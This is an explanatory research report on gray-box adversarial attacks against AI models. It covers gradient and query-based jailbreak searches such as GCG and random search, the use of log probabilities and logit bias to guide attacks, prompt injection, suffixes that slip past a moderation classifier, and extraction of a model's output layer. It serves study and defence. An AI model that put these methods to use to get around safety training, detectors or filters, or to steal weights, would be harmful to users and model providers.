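# Gray-box adversarial attacks: what an attacker gains from partial access to an AI model

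## How an attacker uses knowledge of a model

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning model misbehave by giving it an input designed for that purpose. For example, an image classifier may mislabel a photograph that has been changed too faintly for people to see, or a chatbot may answer a request it was trained to refuse because odd-looking text was added to the end. Researchers call these inputs adversarial inputs or adversarial examples, and they call the chatbot kind jailbreaks. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), dates the earliest known cases to 1988 and lists 2004 work on evading simple spam filters. In 2013, two research groups independently found a general method for attacking neural networks, and both versions required full access to the model.

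Few real attackers are in that position, and researchers classify attacks by how close the attacker comes to it. White-box access means the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, and can compute with them freely. Black-box access means the attacker can send inputs but sees only the final answer, such as a label or text. Gray-box access covers everything between the two. A gray-box attacker might see the probabilities behind each answer, have the public model from which a company built its private one, or own a phone that runs a copy of the model.

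### The attack as a search

The attacker starts from an ordinary input x and a desired output t, and writes down a loss: a number that is large when the model's output is far from t and small when it is close. The attack is then a search for a change to the input that lowers the loss. With images the change also has to be small enough to escape notice:

minimise L(f(x + δ), t) over δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

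Here f is the model, δ holds one change for each colour value in the image, and ε is the largest change allowed. An attacker who would settle for any wrong answer instead pushes the output as far as possible from the correct one. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), gives this version. In its example, a classifier recognises a photograph of a robin with 98.23% confidence. Changes of at most 4/255 per pixel, invisible to a person, make the classifier label it as something else.

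Text does not allow faint changes. A language model reads tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and a token is either there or not. So the attacker picks some positions in the prompt, usually a suffix after the request, and searches for tokens to put there:

minimise −log p(y | request, s) over suffixes s

The target string y is the text the attacker wants the model to output. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a model gives three target tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the string has probability 0.08, and the loss, which is the negative natural log of that probability, is about 2.5.

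In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) chose as their target string an opening phrase that agrees to the request and restates it. A model that has begun to comply tends to continue. The phrase restates the request because a suffix that only has to produce a word of agreement can do so by changing the subject. They rejected the more obvious target, a complete harmful answer, because a request has many possible answers and the model may assign a higher probability to another one.

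### What gradients, scores and labels reveal

For example, a simple spam classifier might read three numbers, a, b and c, compute the score 3a − b + 2c, and mark the input as spam if the score is above zero. The attacker's message has a = 0.4, b = 1.3 and c = 0.3, so its score is 1.2 − 1.3 + 0.6 = 0.5, and the classifier marks it as spam. The attacker may change each number by at most 0.1.

An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient, which lists how fast the score rises with each input, here (3, −1, 2). To lower the score, the attacker decreases a and c and increases b, each by the full 0.1. The score falls by 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6, to −0.1, and the message gets through. All three directions have to be right here, because if the attacker moves b the wrong way, the score falls only to 0.1.

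The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every input value by the full allowance, ε, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. *MagNet* (2017), a paper on defending image classifiers, writes it as x′ = x + ε · sign(∇Loss). The formula uses a plus because the loss measures error on the correct label, which the attacker wants to increase. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, a 2020 survey by Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, mistakenly prints a minus with the same loss, which would reduce the error instead.

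Suppose the attacker sees the score but not the formula. Raising a by 0.01 moves the score from 0.50 to 0.53, so the slope for a is 3. The same test gives scores of 0.49 for b and 0.52 for c, so their slopes are −1 and 2. The attacker can therefore recover the whole gradient with four queries, including one for the unaltered message.

An attacker who sees only "spam" or "not spam" needs more queries, because changing any single number by 0.1 leaves the label as it was. Of the eight ways to move all three numbers up or down by 0.1, only one flips the label, and the other seven all return the same label. Larger changes are more informative, and the attacker can use them when probing because the limit applies only to the message finally sent. Lowering a alone flips the label after a drop of about 0.167. For c the drop is 0.25, and b has to rise by 0.5. A shorter distance to the flip means a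 larger weight, and the reciprocals of the distances for a, c and b, which are 6, 4 and 2, are in the same ratio as the true weights 3, 2 and 1. Locating each flip to within 0.001 by repeated halving takes about ten queries, so the label-only attacker needs thirty-odd queries to learn what an attacker with scores learns in four.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) applies the same trick to language model services that reveal only the most likely token but let customers add a bonus to tokens they choose. The attacker adjusts the bonuses until any token would come out on top if its bonus were raised slightly, then works out the hidden scores from the bonuses. Doing this one token at a time takes N log(B/ε) queries, where N is the number of tokens, B is the largest possible gap between two scores, and ε is now the desired precision.

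For a model with three inputs, estimating a gradient takes only four queries, so having the weights saves little. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and testing them one by one takes about 150,000 score queries. With the weights, a single backward pass (the calculation, running from output to input, that developers also use in training) gives the slopes for all the values and takes only a few times as much computation as one query. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives a figure of 536,406 queries for one gradient of Inception-v3, an image classifier with slightly larger inputs, based on two queries per value, one on either side, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

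To save queries, Chen and colleagues update only a few values at a time, search among coarser changes first, and focus on the pixels that matter most. Their attack came close to the best white-box attack of its day. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) say in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* that score-based methods usually need hundreds to thousands of evaluations per input. Scores can therefore replace gradients, but only with many queries, and much of the research on gray-box attacks is about reducing that number.

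One reason FGSM works better on the toy classifier than on a real network is that the toy classifier's slopes never change. In a real network, the slopes change with the input, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Ciosek and colleagues measured the difference on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, by perturbing the vectors that represent the prompt inside the model. The attack succeeded on 24.5% of harmful requests with one step and on 72.1% with ten.

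### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

An attacker who can only type text cannot perturb those vectors directly, so automatic attacks on chatbots worked poorly for some years. That changed in 2023, when Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which has since become the standard white-box attack on language models.

The difficulty is the number of options. A suffix of 20 tokens, with a vocabulary of 32,000 as in Meta's Llama 2, allows 640,000 different swaps of a single token, far too many to test at every step. GCG cuts the number down as follows:

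1. One backward pass estimates, for every position and every token in the vocabulary, how the loss would change if that token stood there.
2. At each of the 20 positions the attacker keeps the 256 most promising tokens, which leaves 5,120 candidate swaps.
3. The attacker draws 512 of these at random, runs the model on each, and measures the loss exactly.
4. The swap with the lowest loss goes into the suffix, and the procedure starts again, for 500 steps in all.

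The estimate in step 1 is crude. *TAO-Attack* (2026) expresses it as a dot product between the loss gradient at a position and the candidate token's embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the model. A token can therefore rank high because its vector lies far away, even if it points in a poor direction. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) argues more broadly that the gradient describes the loss only close to the current text, while every swap is a jump, and attributes GCG's failures on complex objectives and well-defended models to this mismatch. The exact measurement in step 3 is meant to catch such errors.

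Success seems to depend on the combination. Zou and colleagues tried to make Llama-2-7B-Chat produce exact harmful strings and succeeded for 57% of them. AutoPrompt, an older method that uses the same two stages but chooses one position in advance at each step, succeeded for 3% on the same budget. Two other gradient methods, which optimise a continuous version of the prompt, produced none of them.

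Those models date from 2023. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on newer ones, using GPT-4o to judge the answers. The attack succeeded 62.6% of the time on a model with half a billion weights, 39.9% on one with a billion, and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open 20-billion-weight model. Their paper, *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, concludes that larger models resist better. That may be true, but the three models also differ in maker and training, and the search was much smaller than the original, with 100 candidates per step for 200 steps.

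### What partial knowledge is good for

Unmodified GCG needs the model's weights. An attacker with only partial access can still use that access to guide the search, build a stand-in model, or work out exactly what to target.

GCG uses the gradient only to make a shortlist of token swaps. It chooses from the shortlist by comparing losses, which an attacker can compute from token probabilities if the service returns them. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) describes an attack on a jailbreak detector with and without access to the weights. An attacker who sees only the detector's scores removes each token in turn to find the one that affects the score most, tries 15 similar tokens in its place, and keeps the best one if it lowers the score. An attacker with the weights runs the same search with a better shortlist, because one forward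 and one backward pass are enough to rank every possible swap at every position.

A separate language model can supply better shortlists of candidates. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* uses one trained to repair corrupted text, which also makes the results read more naturally. *AdvPrompter* (2024) trains a second language model to write whole suffixes, using only the target's log probabilities (the logarithms of its token probabilities) as feedback. Training takes a lot of computation, but the attacker does it only once. After that, generating a new suffix takes one or two seconds, compared with 20 minutes to several hours for earlier methods.

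The attacker can also run the search on a stand-in model and send only the result to the target. This works because adversarial inputs transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one model often fools another. Suppose the attacker has trained an imitation of the spam filter that computes 2.5a − 1.2b + 1.6c. Its weights all differ from the real filter's but have the same signs, so FGSM on the imitation gives exactly the change that defeats the real filter. If the imitation had +0.2b instead, the attacker would lower b, the real score would fall only to 0.1, and the attack would fail. The stand-in's slopes have to roughly match the target's, but they don't have to be exact.

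An attacker can therefore use anything that makes the stand-in more like the target, including the target's architecture, its training data, its answers to many queries, or the base model it was built from. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, say that attackers who know the architecture build a more accurate stand-in and do better than attackers who know nothing about the target. Zou and colleagues found that suffixes made with GCG on small open models also worked on commercial chatbots.

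In one artificial case, an approximate gradient worked less well than the true one, and the gap widened with more steps. Ciosek and colleagues trained a simple linear formula to estimate a model's gradient from its internal state, in order to save computing time. On the language model Qwen3-4B, a single step succeeded 6.8% of the time with the estimated gradient and 12.6% with the true one. Ten steps succeeded 3.9% of the time with the estimate, less often than a single step, and 35.6% with the true gradient. An attacker using a stand-in model may well face a similar problem, because a long search can end up exploiting quirks of the stand-in that the target does not share.

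Knowledge of a model can also change the problem the attacker tries to solve. A chatbot service wraps the user's text in a fixed format, with markers for who is speaking and often a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). An attacker who knows this format can compute the loss on the text the model will actually receive, rather than optimising for a slightly different input.

An attacker can use knowledge of a defence in the same way. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) attacks a detector that looks inside the model for signs of a jailbreak. It keeps GCG's token search but changes the loss, which falls both when the model complies and when the detector does not flag the prompt. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence it faces is called an adaptive attack, and it can completely overturn a defence's reported results. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*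 (2017) proposed altering images before classifying them, for instance by dropping random pixels and filling them in. In one set of tests, the attacker had all of the classifier's weights but did not know about the alteration, and the best defences kept accuracy above 60% under the strongest attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reproduced those figures, then defeated every one of the defences with attacks that took the alterations into account.

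An attacker who knows how a defence is designed can use that knowledge both to work out what the attack must defeat and to build a copy to test it on. *MagNet* put a detector and a repair step in front of a classifier, and claimed that an attacker who knew about both, but not their weights, would fail. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), the attacker trains a private copy of the defence and uses it to build adversarial images that also fool the original.

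### Conflicting meanings of "gray-box"

Papers disagree on what "gray-box" means, most clearly when the attacker can see token log probabilities. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) calls this attacker gray-box. *TASO* (2025) calls the same attacker black-box, citing OpenAI's service, which gave log probabilities for up to 20 tokens. *SelfGrader* (2026) counts access to logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities, as white-box. *ZOO* presents its attack as black-box, though it depends on confidence scores throughout. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) describes gray-box attackers as those who can observe the model's responses, and black-box attackers as those who can only send it inputs. By that definition, every ordinary chatbot user would be gray-box.

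Work on image classifiers mostly uses the word for knowledge of the design or of the defence:

| Work | What the gray-box attacker has | What the attacker lacks |
|---|---|---|
| *AdvPrompter* | Token log probabilities | Gradients |
| Wei and colleagues | Query access and the architecture | Weights |
| Guo and colleagues | The architecture, or similar training data | Weights |
| *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* | The architecture and weights | Knowledge of the defence |
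| *MagNet* | The classifier, and the design and training data of the defence | The defence's weights |

Machado and colleagues trace the term "gray-box" to *MagNet* but define it differently. Their gray-box attacker knows the model and nothing about the defence. *MagNet* defines a gray-box attacker as one who knows everything about the defence except its weights, and even its black-box attacker has the entire classifier. NIST lists several kinds of gray-box attacker, including one who knows the architecture but not the weights and one who has the weights but not the training data.

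These attackers can't be ranked simply from weak to strong. An attacker who has all the weights but knows nothing about the defence is far better off in one respect than a customer who can read log probabilities, but possibly worse off in another. The claim that a system withstands gray-box attack therefore means very little unless it specifies what the attacker had. This report uses "gray-box access" in the broad sense, which is the useful one, to mean any access that gives more than the final answer and less than the weights, and it states each time what the attacker has. By this definition, *ZOO* is a gray-box attack. Knowledge of a defence is a separate matter, since an attacker at any level of access may or may not have it.

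### Success rates and query counts

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended output. It is easy to measure for image classifiers, because the label either changes or does not. For chatbots, someone has to decide whether an answer really complies with the request and what counts as one attempt.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, take apart an example. An earlier study had compared its own jailbreak method with GCG on Llama-2-13B-Chat and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. GCG got one response per request. The other method got 392, from 49 settings with eight samples each, and a scoring model picked the most promising. A request that works only once in a hundred tries will work at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent a set of harmful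 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times each, unaltered and at a very random setting, at least one response complied for 83% of them, with no attack at all. (They also found that a good many requests in that set were not clearly harmful to begin with.)

The judge matters about as much. Tan and colleagues scored the same kind of attack on the smallest of their models in two ways. Searching the answers for stock refusal phrases gave 93.3%; asking GPT-4o whether the answer was harmful gave the 62.6% above. A judge's errors can also fall unevenly on different models. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

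TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures it mistakes for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the case of two models that are equally vulnerable, with α at 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. Depending on which way the judge errs, one model can come out at 60% and the other at 46%.

The query count is the number of inputs the attacker sends to the target, including any used to train a stand-in, but not computation on the attacker's own machines. A full GCG run tests 500 × 512 = 256,000 candidate prompts. If the attacker runs it on a stand-in, the run adds no queries, and testing the finished suffix on the target adds one. The operator of a service can log queries, charge for them or cut them off, but can't do this to a search that runs on someone else's hardware.

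## Token probabilities returned by language model services

The company that runs a language model decides how many of the model's token scores customers see through its API, the interface programs use to send requests and receive answers. It could return the logits (raw scores) of all tokens, but according to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, no known production service did so in 2024. Services that return any scores usually return log probabilities for the few most likely tokens. OpenAI returned five in February 2024 and later 20.

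Some services let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens with a setting called logit bias. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* gives its range as −100 to 100. A bias of −100 in effect bans the token, and 100 forces it. Developers use the setting to restrict a model to a permitted set of words. An attacker can use it to push an unlikely token into the list of most likely tokens, where its log probability becomes visible.

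### Which services return them in 2026

OpenAI's most capable models no longer return log probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the setting from any request in which the model reasons before answering, and developers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. They can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so an attacker can still get log probabilities from those models. OpenAI's earlier guide, *Using GPT-5.2*, also allows log probabilities only with reasoning off, and the first GPT-5 models reject any request that asks for them. A post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, traces the restriction back to o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model. OpenAI describes the restriction as a compatibility issue and does not present it as a security measure.

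Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, lists log probabilities and logit bias as unsupported on reasoning models. *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic returns only text from Claude. Google's practice is less clear. An undated reply to Jiri_Podivin in the Google developer forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* says that Gemini does not return log probabilities through its OpenAI-compatible interface, but does not cover Gemini's own interface.

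The best-known attacks that use log probabilities therefore belong to 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI's leading models still returned them.

### Random search for jailbreaks

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, did without the gradient that GCG uses to shortlist token swaps. They wrapped each harmful request in a hand-written template, a set of rules about how the model should answer, and added a suffix of 25 tokens. The search then repeats three steps:

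1. Replace a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix.
2. Send the prompt and read the log probability that the answer starts with a chosen word of agreement.
3. Keep the change if the number went up, and undo it if not.

If a change to the prompt raises the log probability of an agreeable first word from −10 to −8, the chance of that word rises from about 0.005% to 0.03%. The model almost certainly refuses both times, so only the log probability shows that the change helped.

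The search runs for up to 10,000 steps and can restart up to ten times, though one run was usually enough. For hard requests, it saves effort by starting from a suffix that worked on an easier one. The limit of 20 reported tokens did little to stop the search, because the template could usually bring the chosen word into the list. Noise was a bigger obstacle. When Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same prompt 1,000 times, with all randomness nominally off, the log probability of the most likely token ranged from roughly −0.66 to −0.54. The search can't reliably detect improvements smaller than this variation.

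They tested 50 harmful requests and counted a success only when GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the answer full marks:

| Model | Template alone | With random search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | 100% |
| R2D2-7B | 90% | 100% |

The middle column understates what log probabilities contributed. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose the template's rules one at a time on GPT-3.5 Turbo by checking how each changed the log probability of the first word. On GPT-4o that template succeeded 0% of the time, and random search barely helped. They then used log probabilities to rewrite the template by hand, which raised the success rate to 72% before any search, so most of the gain on GPT-4o came from this manual work.

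The starting point also made a large difference for R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. Random search with the standard template had a success rate of only 12%, while a different template containing an example of a compliant answer reached 90% without any search.

Anthropic's API returned no log probabilities to guide a search, so the attackers reused suffixes they had optimised on GPT-4. These worked on 100% of requests to Claude 3 Sonnet, 98% to Claude 3 Haiku and 96% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but on none to Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus. Withholding log probabilities therefore did not protect some Claude models, because attackers could use the ones OpenAI provided. Anthropic's API also let customers write the opening words of Claude's answer. With that feature and the template, the attack succeeded on every request to every Claude model tested without any search, though Claude 2.1 took up to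 100 tries and the judge produced around 20% false positives on it.

### Exact strings and a moderation service

The attack in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) aims to make the target output an exact harmful string, which is harder than a jailbreak. It keeps GCG's two stages but replaces the gradient with a small open model on the attacker's machine. At each step this model scores 8,192 random token swaps, and the attacker sends only the best 32 to the target. Because the small model only has to produce a decent shortlist, it can resemble the target much less closely than a stand-in used for transfer. With Vicuna 13B used to score the swaps and Vicuna 7B, another open model, as the target, the attack produced 38.8% of the strings, while transfer alone produced none.

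OpenAI's service reported only the top five tokens, and the tokens of a harmful string are rarely among them. Hayase and colleagues used logit bias to lift each one into view and then corrected for the bias. If a token has probability p′ after the attacker adds a bias b, its true probability is

p = p′ / (eᵇ(1 − p′) + p′)

For example, a bias of 5 raises a token's probability from its true value of 0.001 to about 0.129. Putting 0.129 into the formula gives 0.001 again.

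The attack made GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct output 79.6% of 574 target strings for at most ten cents each, and 86.0% for at most twenty. The whole experiment cost $80. Much of this success depended on the starting prompt, which repeated the target string as many times as would fit. Because the model tends to continue a repetition, this prompt alone produced 28% of the strings. When the attack started from random prompts, it succeeded on two of 20 strings.

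The second target was text-moderation-007, a free OpenAI service that flags harmful text. It gives the text a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm and flags each category whose score exceeds a threshold. Hayase and colleagues had no model resembling it, so they used only random swaps and queries. They minimised the sum of the scores, which did not require knowing the thresholds, since OpenAI does not publish them.

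The first attack used a single suffix meant to hide any harmful string. The suffix was optimised on 20 strings and tested on the other 554. A 20-token suffix got 99.2% of them past the service after 2,000 requests, and a 5-token suffix got 94.8% past after 40,000. Each request carried 32 candidate texts, so 2,000 requests amounted to 64,000 scored texts. Suffixes made for one string at a time needed only ten requests, or 320 scored texts, to reach 83.8% with 5 tokens and 91.4% with 20. However, the service failed to flag about 34% of the strings even without a suffix. Excluding those, the 5-token suffixes made for individual strings hid about three quarters of the strings that the service would otherwise have caught.

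These suffixes look like random tokens, and Hayase and colleagues expect that a filter for improbable text would stop them. Hayase and colleagues also show that withholding a language model's log probabilities does not help if the safety classifier used alongside it returns detailed scores.

### What log probabilities reveal about the weights

A model's last step multiplies its internal state, a list of h numbers, by a fixed matrix W to produce one logit for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary. This matrix is the model's output layer and has l rows and h columns. The hidden dimension, or width, h is much smaller than l. The smallest Llama model, for example, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

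This difference in size is what leaks information. Take a model with five tokens and a width of two:

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, state (1, 2) | Prompt 2, state (3, 1) | Prompt 3, state (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| E | (−1, 3) | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The attacker sees the logits for the three prompts but neither W nor the states. The attacker can still notice that every logit for prompt 3 is twice the logit for prompt 1 minus the logit for prompt 2. For token E, this gives 2 × 5 − 0 = 10. Five unrelated numbers would hardly ever fit this pattern. These do because a state has only two numbers, so the state for prompt 3 must be some combination of the other two, and multiplying by W preserves the combination. The logits for every further prompt will also be some combination of the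 logits for prompts 1 and 2.

For the general case, put the logits for n prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix Q, and the n states side by side as the columns of a matrix H. Then

Q = W · H

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. Every column of Q is a combination of the h columns of W, so the rank of Q is at most h. The rank equals h if the columns of W are independent, so that independent states give independent columns of Q, and if the prompts produce h independent states, which more than h random prompts almost always do. The attacker therefore sends random prompts until new answers stop raising the rank, which then equals the width h.

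Rounding errors prevent any column from being an exact combination of others, so the attacker instead computes the singular values of Q and looks for where they drop sharply to nearly zero. These values measure how much the answers vary in each independent direction. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* reports a width within one of the correct value for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it reports 757 instead of 768, because the trained model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

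Real services return log probabilities, which differ from logits by a constant that changes from prompt to prompt. These constants can raise the rank by one. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same leak at the same time. Their paper, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, removes the constants by subtracting each column's average from its entries. In the example, the log probabilities for prompt 1 are −4.19, −3.19, −2.19, −5.19 and −0.19, with an average of −2.99. Subtracting it leaves −1.2, −0.2, 0.8, −2.2 and 2.8. Subtracting the average logit, 2.2, from the logits gives the same numbers.

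The attacker also needs numbers for far more than five tokens, and logit bias again supplies them. Adding a large bias B to four tokens puts them in the top five next to the model's own first choice, R. If y stands for a reported log probability and z for a logit, then for each boosted token i

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Each query gives four logits relative to R, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. An attacker who only wants the width, h, can skip most of them, because logits for slightly more than h tokens are enough.

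### From the width to the output layer

An attacker who has found the width is close to having the output layer too. In the example, the columns for prompts 1 and 2 are W multiplied by a two-by-two matrix G that holds the two states. The attacker does not know G, so they have the layer only in unknown coordinates. More queries cannot resolve the ambiguity, because logits alone never determine W exactly. The full attack computes W · G from the singular value decomposition of Q, which averages out rounding errors over many prompts.

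With OpenAI's permission, the team behind *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* tried the method on five of its models:

| Model | Width | Cost of the width | Cost of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

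OpenAI confirmed all five widths. According to one passage in the paper, layer extraction also worked on all five models, but the detailed results give recovered layers only for ada and babbage. The team did not run the last stage on the other three, to protect the weights. The two recovered layers matched the real ones with a typical error of 0.0005 to 0.0007 per weight, after the team had used the real weights to work out G. The attack took many queries, up to 20 million for ada's layer, but each one was very cheap.

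OpenAI asked the team not to publish the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, but Finlayson and colleagues estimated it for under $1,000, using nearly 6,000 outputs collected in February 2024. The singular values of these outputs dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Because widths are traditionally powers of two, they guessed that the width was 4,096 and that corrupted outputs had inflated the count. The power-of-two argument is weak, since babbage-002, another OpenAI model, has a width of 1,536. Their data support an upper limit of about 4,650 better than a width of 4,096.

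### How OpenAI and Google responded

Around September 2023, OpenAI stopped returning log probabilities for the tokens in a customer's prompt, which made both kinds of attack more expensive. In March 2024, it changed logit bias so that it no longer affects the reported list of most likely tokens. This change disabled the correction formula of Hayase and colleagues and the four-tokens-per-query method. Google, whose PaLM-2 service was also vulnerable, changed its API as well.

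After these changes, the attack is still possible but takes more queries. An attacker who can still set biases can find the logits by observing which token ranks highest. The best version takes 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 before. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs once a service removes logit bias, but customers would then lose a useful setting. The restrictions Microsoft lists for reasoning models remove both log probabilities and logit bias, which blocks every version of the attack described here.

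*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* also proposes milder defences. A service could replace logit bias with a list of banned words, limit the number of biased queries per prompt, or add noise to the logits. It could also add fake dimensions to the output layer after training. In a test on GPT-2 Small, this made the model's width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768.

### Whether the layer helps an attacker

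Neither paper tested whether a recovered output layer makes an adversarial attack stronger. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* says that the layer might improve other attacks, but it leaves the question to future work and identifies no immediate practical consequences.

Knowing a model's output layer would probably help a jailbreak attacker little. GCG needs a gradient computed through every layer, from the output back to the input, and the output layer gives the attacker only the first step. Finlayson and colleagues found that someone who knows this layer can reconstruct the probabilities of all tokens from about h of them, where h is the model's hidden dimension. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, this cuts the number of queries from 20,000 to about 800. But a jailbreak search needs the probability of only one token per prompt, and before March 2024 an attacker could get that from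 a single query with a logit bias.

Two of the uses that Finlayson and colleagues suggest look more promising for an attacker. The layer can reveal tokens that the model can never output, and these might provoke odd behaviour. It also works as a fingerprint, because a match with a public model's layer shows the attacker which model to use as a stand-in, though the provider can prevent the match with a little further training.

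### Asking the model to compare two inputs

Without log probabilities, an attacker can't measure progress unless another part of the service provides a measure, such as the loss reported during fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues asked whether the model itself could provide such a measure in words. Their attacker sees only text and uses no other model.

Asking models to rate their confidence between 1 and 100 failed. As Zhang and colleagues gradually altered an image of a dog, they repeatedly asked Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that reads images, for its confidence that the picture contained a dog. It nearly always answered 0, 5 or 95, which is too coarse to show the effect of small changes. Models also often refused to rate jailbreak prompts.

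Asking the model to compare two inputs worked better. The attacker shows it the current input and a slightly changed one, asks which is closer to the goal, and keeps the one it picks. Because Qwen's weights are public, Zhang and colleagues could check its choices against its actual logits. It wrongly picked the new image only when the two were nearly equal. More often, it rejected a real improvement, which slows the search but does not misdirect it.

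They tried this in three settings. In the first, the attacker changed coloured squares in 57 photographs until the model no longer reported the object in them. The second was prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a document to summarise, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Here an attack counted as a success when the model carried out the hidden action, such as sending an email. The third was jailbreaks, with the same 50 requests that Andriushchenko and colleagues used. The table gives some of the success rates:

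| Setting and model | Before the search | Search with log probabilities | Search with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0% | 82.5% | 47.4% |
| Images, GPT-4o mini | 0% | 87.7% | 50.8% |
| Images, Claude Opus 4 | 0% | not available | 26.3% |
| Injection, GPT-4o mini | 32.1% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| Injection, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 76.8% | 75.0% |
| Injection, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.8% | not available | 62.5% |
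| Jailbreak, GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreak, GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% |
| Jailbreak, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | not available | 40% |

On images, withholding log probabilities gave real protection in most cases. It helped less when the attacker started with an image that already fooled open models. GPT-4o mini then failed on 94.7% of images when the attacker used comparisons and 98.2% when the attacker used log probabilities, but transfer alone reached 92.9%. On Claude Opus 4, comparisons raised the failure rate from 31.6% with transfer alone to 64.9%. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 32/255, eight times as much as in the robin example. Zhang and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible, but in one logged answer the model mentions a purple square covering the fish.

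Log probabilities and comparisons worked about equally well for prompt injection. On each of the two GPT models, the results differed by only one of 56 test cases. For jailbreaks, comparisons equalled or beat log probabilities on every model that offered both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pushing GPT-4.1 mini directly towards a word of agreement triggers its defences, while asking it to compare two prompts looks harmless.

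The jailbreak figures should be read with some caution, however. The searches started from templates that Andriushchenko and colleagues had built with the help of log probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues started from a random suffix instead, success on Claude Sonnet 3.5 fell from 100% to 78%. The successful searches were also very short, averaging 4.9 queries on GPT-4.1 mini and 6.1 on GPT-4 Turbo, so some of the gain may come simply from trying several suffixes. Testing a search that accepted changes at random would have measured how much, but Zhang and colleagues compared their method only with no search and with a search guided by log probabilities.

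Zhang and colleagues also conclude that larger and more capable models are easier to attack because they judge such comparisons better. The Qwen models fit this well. On images, the attack succeeded 5.3% of the time on the model with 3 billion weights, 21.0% with 7 billion and 47.4% with 72 billion. The smallest model chose whichever image came first, even after the researchers swapped the order. With log probabilities, the success rate instead fell from 93.0% on the smallest model to 82.5% on the largest, so the larger models were not simply easier to attack in general.

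Outside that family, the evidence is mixed. The attack succeeded less often on GPT-5 mini (35.1%) than on GPT-4o mini (50.8%), and less often on Claude Opus 4 (26.3%) than on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 (45.6%). Zhang and colleagues checked the comparisons against real logits on only one model, so the evidence for the claim about calibration is mostly success rates, which also depend on how each company trained its models to resist attack.

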